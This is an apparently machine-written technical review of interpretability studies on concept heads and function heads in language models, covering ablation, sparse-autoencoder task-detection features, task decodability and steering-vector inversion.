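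The other four rows support the second step of the argument but weaken the third. A function head's output from a French prompt strongly promotes the right English answer, and its output from a multiple-choice prompt promotes the right open-ended answer. So function heads supply something that works in more than one format, even though their outputs change direction with the format. The model could therefore be relying on abstract information that these heads carry, so evidence that it doesn't rely on concept heads is not evidence against its use of abstract concepts.

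As with the steering tests, a control with a different relation, such as plurals, would show whether the signal is specific to antonyms or only makes the model follow the examples.

An opening bracket appeared when Opiełka and colleagues added a multiple-choice function vector to the query "salty". That vector was the sum of five heads' outputs, multiplied by 10. In the second row, one head's output at its ordinary strength raised the right open-ended answer by 23 points on average, which makes it more likely that the bracket came partly from steering too hard.

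### What patching one head at a time can miss

All of these tests change a single head. That can give the wrong impression when heads work together, and the type of error depends on the test. Take two heads that carry information about the relation:

| Test | The answer needs both heads | Either head is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore one head in a corrupted prompt | No effect | Effect |
| Remove one head from an intact prompt | Effect | No effect |
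| Restore or remove both heads | Effect | Effect |

The search for function heads restores one head at a time in a corrupted prompt, so it would miss a concept head whose output helps only when combined with another head's. Removing heads one at a time would miss a head that has a duplicate.

The search can also miss redundant heads if each supplies only part of the signal. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted prompt and ten heads each add 1 to its log-odds. Restoring one head raises the probability to 2.7%, while restoring all ten raises it to over 99%. A single head that adds 4 would raise it to 36% and rank far above any of the ten, although together they contribute much more. This happens because a probability near zero rises slowly at first as the log-odds increase, so AIE is higher for a head that carries a large part of the signal alone than for heads that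 share it.

The sum of several heads' outputs can steer the model even when each head has a very small effect, as with Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors.

In the zero-shot steering experiments, adding as many as five of the top concept heads together had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that these heads only need one another. They may still need the function heads. One could test this by restoring both kinds of head in the same corrupted prompt and checking whether the gain exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

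### Removing heads in 17 models

Pinier and colleagues ran the opposite test on their abstract patterns, removing heads while the model processed intact prompts. They ranked the heads of 17 models by concept score and by causal effect, then zeroed the outputs of more and more heads, starting from the top of each ranking. At each stage, they compared the model's accuracy on 200 English multiple-choice problems with its average accuracy after removing each of five random sets of the same number of heads.

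Removing function heads reduced accuracy the most. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 125 of them (2.4% of all heads) cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, and removing 800 cut it to zero. Averaged over the 17 models, the largest gap between removing function heads and removing random heads was 42.6 points, when 12.5% of the heads were removed. The researchers ranked the function heads on open-ended problems, so this is also evidence that the same heads are important in multiple choice.

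But removing concept heads was damaging too. The loss beyond random removal reached 20.7 points, after 19.5% of the heads were gone.

This qualifies the claim that concept heads have no causal role in ordinary in-context learning, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Completing a pattern by copying an earlier item is a different task from finding an antonym. The number of heads also differs. In a model with 5,120 heads, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, compared with five in a concept vector. Setting a head to zero at every token also removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to the pattern.

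Some of the damage may come from removing function heads that also have high concept scores. Removing 1,000 of Llama 3.1 70B's heads at random would remove about 24 of its 125 most important function heads. If the top 1,000 concept heads included function heads at three times the chance rate, as the top 100 did for verbal relations, removing them would remove about 73. Excluding heads that rank high on both measures from the removal, as Yin and Steinhardt did with function and induction heads, would avoid this problem.

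The location of the heads also complicates the comparison, because the random sets came from all layers while the best concept heads are in the middle. Another result from Pinier and colleagues suggests that location can matter a lot. They identified "novelty heads", which attend to the item that appears only once in a sequence. Removing the top 800 of these from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy by 8 points, much less than removing 800 random heads. But removing just 130 novelty heads, chosen from roughly the same middle layers as 130 "repetition heads", lowered accuracy by 15 points. Removing the repetition heads, which attend to repeated items, lowered it by only 5.5 points. The middle layers therefore contain both important and unimportant heads, and random sets drawn from those layers would be a fairer comparison for the concept heads.

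Removing the repetition heads made the model less accurate but caused no measurable loss of information about the pattern in later concept heads. A simple classifier still identified the right pattern from those heads' outputs every time. The similarities among these outputs also agreed across formats about as well as before, with a correlation of 0.40 before the removal and 0.43 after it.

This is a small but useful example of the two differing. The classifier stayed at 100% after every removal in this experiment, including the one that lowered the model's performance by 15 points, so it may be too easy a test to reveal moderate damage.

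### Do concept heads detect the task for function heads?

If concept heads aren't the main cause of the answer, Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation, which function heads then use to carry out the task. Concept heads might instead be a backup circuit that operates independently of the function heads, they suggest. It may also be that concept heads play no part in answering these prompts and encode relations for some other purpose.

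There is good evidence that at least one model separates detecting a task from executing it. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 1 2B with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Passing a task vector directly through an SAE gave many irrelevant features, so the researchers adjusted the feature weights to use as few features as possible while keeping the vector's effect on zero-shot prompts. In tests on several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features.

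They found two groups of features in few-shot prompts:

| Features | Share of activation on the arrows | Share on the answers in the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task detection | 0% | 97% |
| Task execution | 90% | 6% |

Detection features respond when an example has just been completed, and execution features respond when an answer comes next. In ordinary text, one execution feature for antonyms responds to the "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the second word appears. When the researchers removed the directions of the detection features, the matching execution features became much less active. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

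Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept and function heads might work in parallel because they are in similar layers. This result weakens that argument. In Gemma 1 2B, steering worked best at layer 11 for detection features and layer 12 for execution features, so detection can feed execution from only one layer earlier. Comparing the average depths of two groups of heads wouldn't reveal such a short sequence.

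Concept heads are harder to match with these detection features. Used as steering vectors, the detection features improved the model's predictions for their own tasks on zero-shot prompts, whereas concept vectors had almost no zero-shot effect. Opiełka and colleagues also measured concept heads at the last token, where detection features are almost inactive. A concept head could move information from the detection features at earlier tokens to the last one, but then restoring the head's output should have helped to restore the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues also used only one prompt layout, with arrows, so their experiment doesn't show whether detection features stay the same in multiple-choice prompts.

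### A well-encoded task can still go wrong

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe a similar division on a larger scale, with an encoder in the earlier layers and a decoder in the later ones. They start from the equation

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | D) dz

where D is the set of examples, x is the query, y is the answer and z is the task. The term p(z | D) stands for encoding, in which the model infers the task from the examples. The term p(y | x, z) stands for decoding, in which it applies the task to the query.

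To measure encoding, the researchers took each prompt's activations just before the answer and found the ten other prompts with the most similar activations. They counted a prompt as correct if most of those ten belonged to the same task, and they call the share of correct prompts "task decodability". The tasks were hard to tell apart by their inputs. One group of tasks asked for the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and the other applied operations such as AND and XOR to binary numbers.

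In Llama 3.1 8B, decodability peaked in the middle layers, and the model was usually more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Patching in a task's average activation improved performance by up to about 14% for tasks that were easy to decode, compared with about 2% for tasks that were hard to decode.

The researchers then tried to improve encoding by training only the first ten layers, only the last ten, or by using a prompt that gave a clearer signal of the task. These are the averages for each group of tasks:

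| | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Clearer prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that training the early layers worked best and that better encoding went along with better accuracy. But the last two rows suggest that a model can encode a task well and still fail to carry it out, or get much better at a task without encoding it any better. The clearer prompt made parts of speech almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only nine points. Training the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 points and left decodability unchanged.

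Opiełka and colleagues link the encoder to concept heads and execution to function heads. The link to execution is doubtful because function vectors work only if later layers can still process them. In Han and colleagues' terms, a function vector looks more like an encoded task that the decoder uses. Concept and function heads might then both belong to the encoder, and most of the execution would happen after them.

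### Backup heads, or no connection

The backup explanation has precedents. Opiełka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models had several partly redundant circuits, and when researchers removed some components, others compensated. If concept heads are such a backup, removing them should do little harm while the function heads are working, and they should take over when the function heads are removed.

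Neither happened clearly on the abstract patterns. Removing concept heads reduced accuracy in all 17 models. Removing 125 function heads brought Llama 3.1 70B below chance, although most of its concept heads were presumably still in place. Overlap between the rankings could account for some of the damage from removing concept heads, but it is hard to see why an effective backup would give so little protection. For verbal relations such as antonyms, the backup explanation has not been ruled out.

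The AmbiguousICL results are the strongest evidence against the idea that concept heads are unconnected to the task. Adding a concept vector made the model favour the right relation, so later layers can respond to these heads' outputs. However, the vectors were 10 or 15 times their normal strength, so the results don't show that the heads' outputs affect the answer at their normal strength.

Removing the concept heads while the model answers antonym prompts, and recording the function heads' outputs, would help to distinguish the explanations. If concept heads detect the relation for function heads, those outputs should change. If concept heads are a backup, the outputs should stay the same, but removing the function heads should increase the concept heads' effect on the answer. If the two kinds of head are unconnected, neither change should occur.

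### When a good detector steers badly

Other studies of steering have found that the components that best recognise a concept often differ from those that best produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each SAE feature two scores, both based on the feature's top tokens in the logit lens. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when a researcher amplifies the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

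Concept heads resemble the features with high input scores because researchers pick out both by what they respond to. The resemblance is only partial, because the concept score doesn't involve the logit lens, and the tests covered residual-stream features in Gemma 2 models rather than attention heads. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, with several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

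Conversely, some vectors steer well but don't resemble the model's representation of the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into SAE features and looked for the features that matched each concept. These never appeared among the top 20 more than 0.4% of the time. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Some other vectors did align with SAE features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax, much as function vectors contain format information. These results depend on the SAE having a suitable feature for each concept. If it split "antonym" among many features, or missed it, a vector could encode the concept and still fail the test.

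Some vectors that detect a trait well even steer the model away from it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) made difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads, covering traits including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector ranked a wealth-seeking text above a text without the trait 97% of the time. But the more of that vector they added, the less likely the model was to choose wealth-seeking answers.

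The researchers collected 45 of these inverted vectors, three for each combination of three models and five traits. They searched for the strongest cases, so 45 isn't a measure of how common inversion is. They predicted whether a vector was inverted by adding it and checking later heads that also detected the trait. Those heads usually responded as if the trait were more present when the vector was ordinary, and less present when it was inverted. This rule correctly classified 81% of a set of 90 vectors, half of them inverted. Using it to decide which heads' vectors to reverse in a standard steering method improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, which suggests that inversion is common enough among good detectors to matter in practice.

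Opiełka and colleagues add the outputs of all selected concept heads with the same sign, so heads whose outputs work against the relation could cancel part of the others' effect. Concept vectors had positive effects on AmbiguousICL prompts, so it's unlikely that most of the selected heads work against the relation, but one or two in a group of five could still weaken the sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, the concept vector comes from a single head, so cancellation between heads can't explain the weak zero-shot effect.
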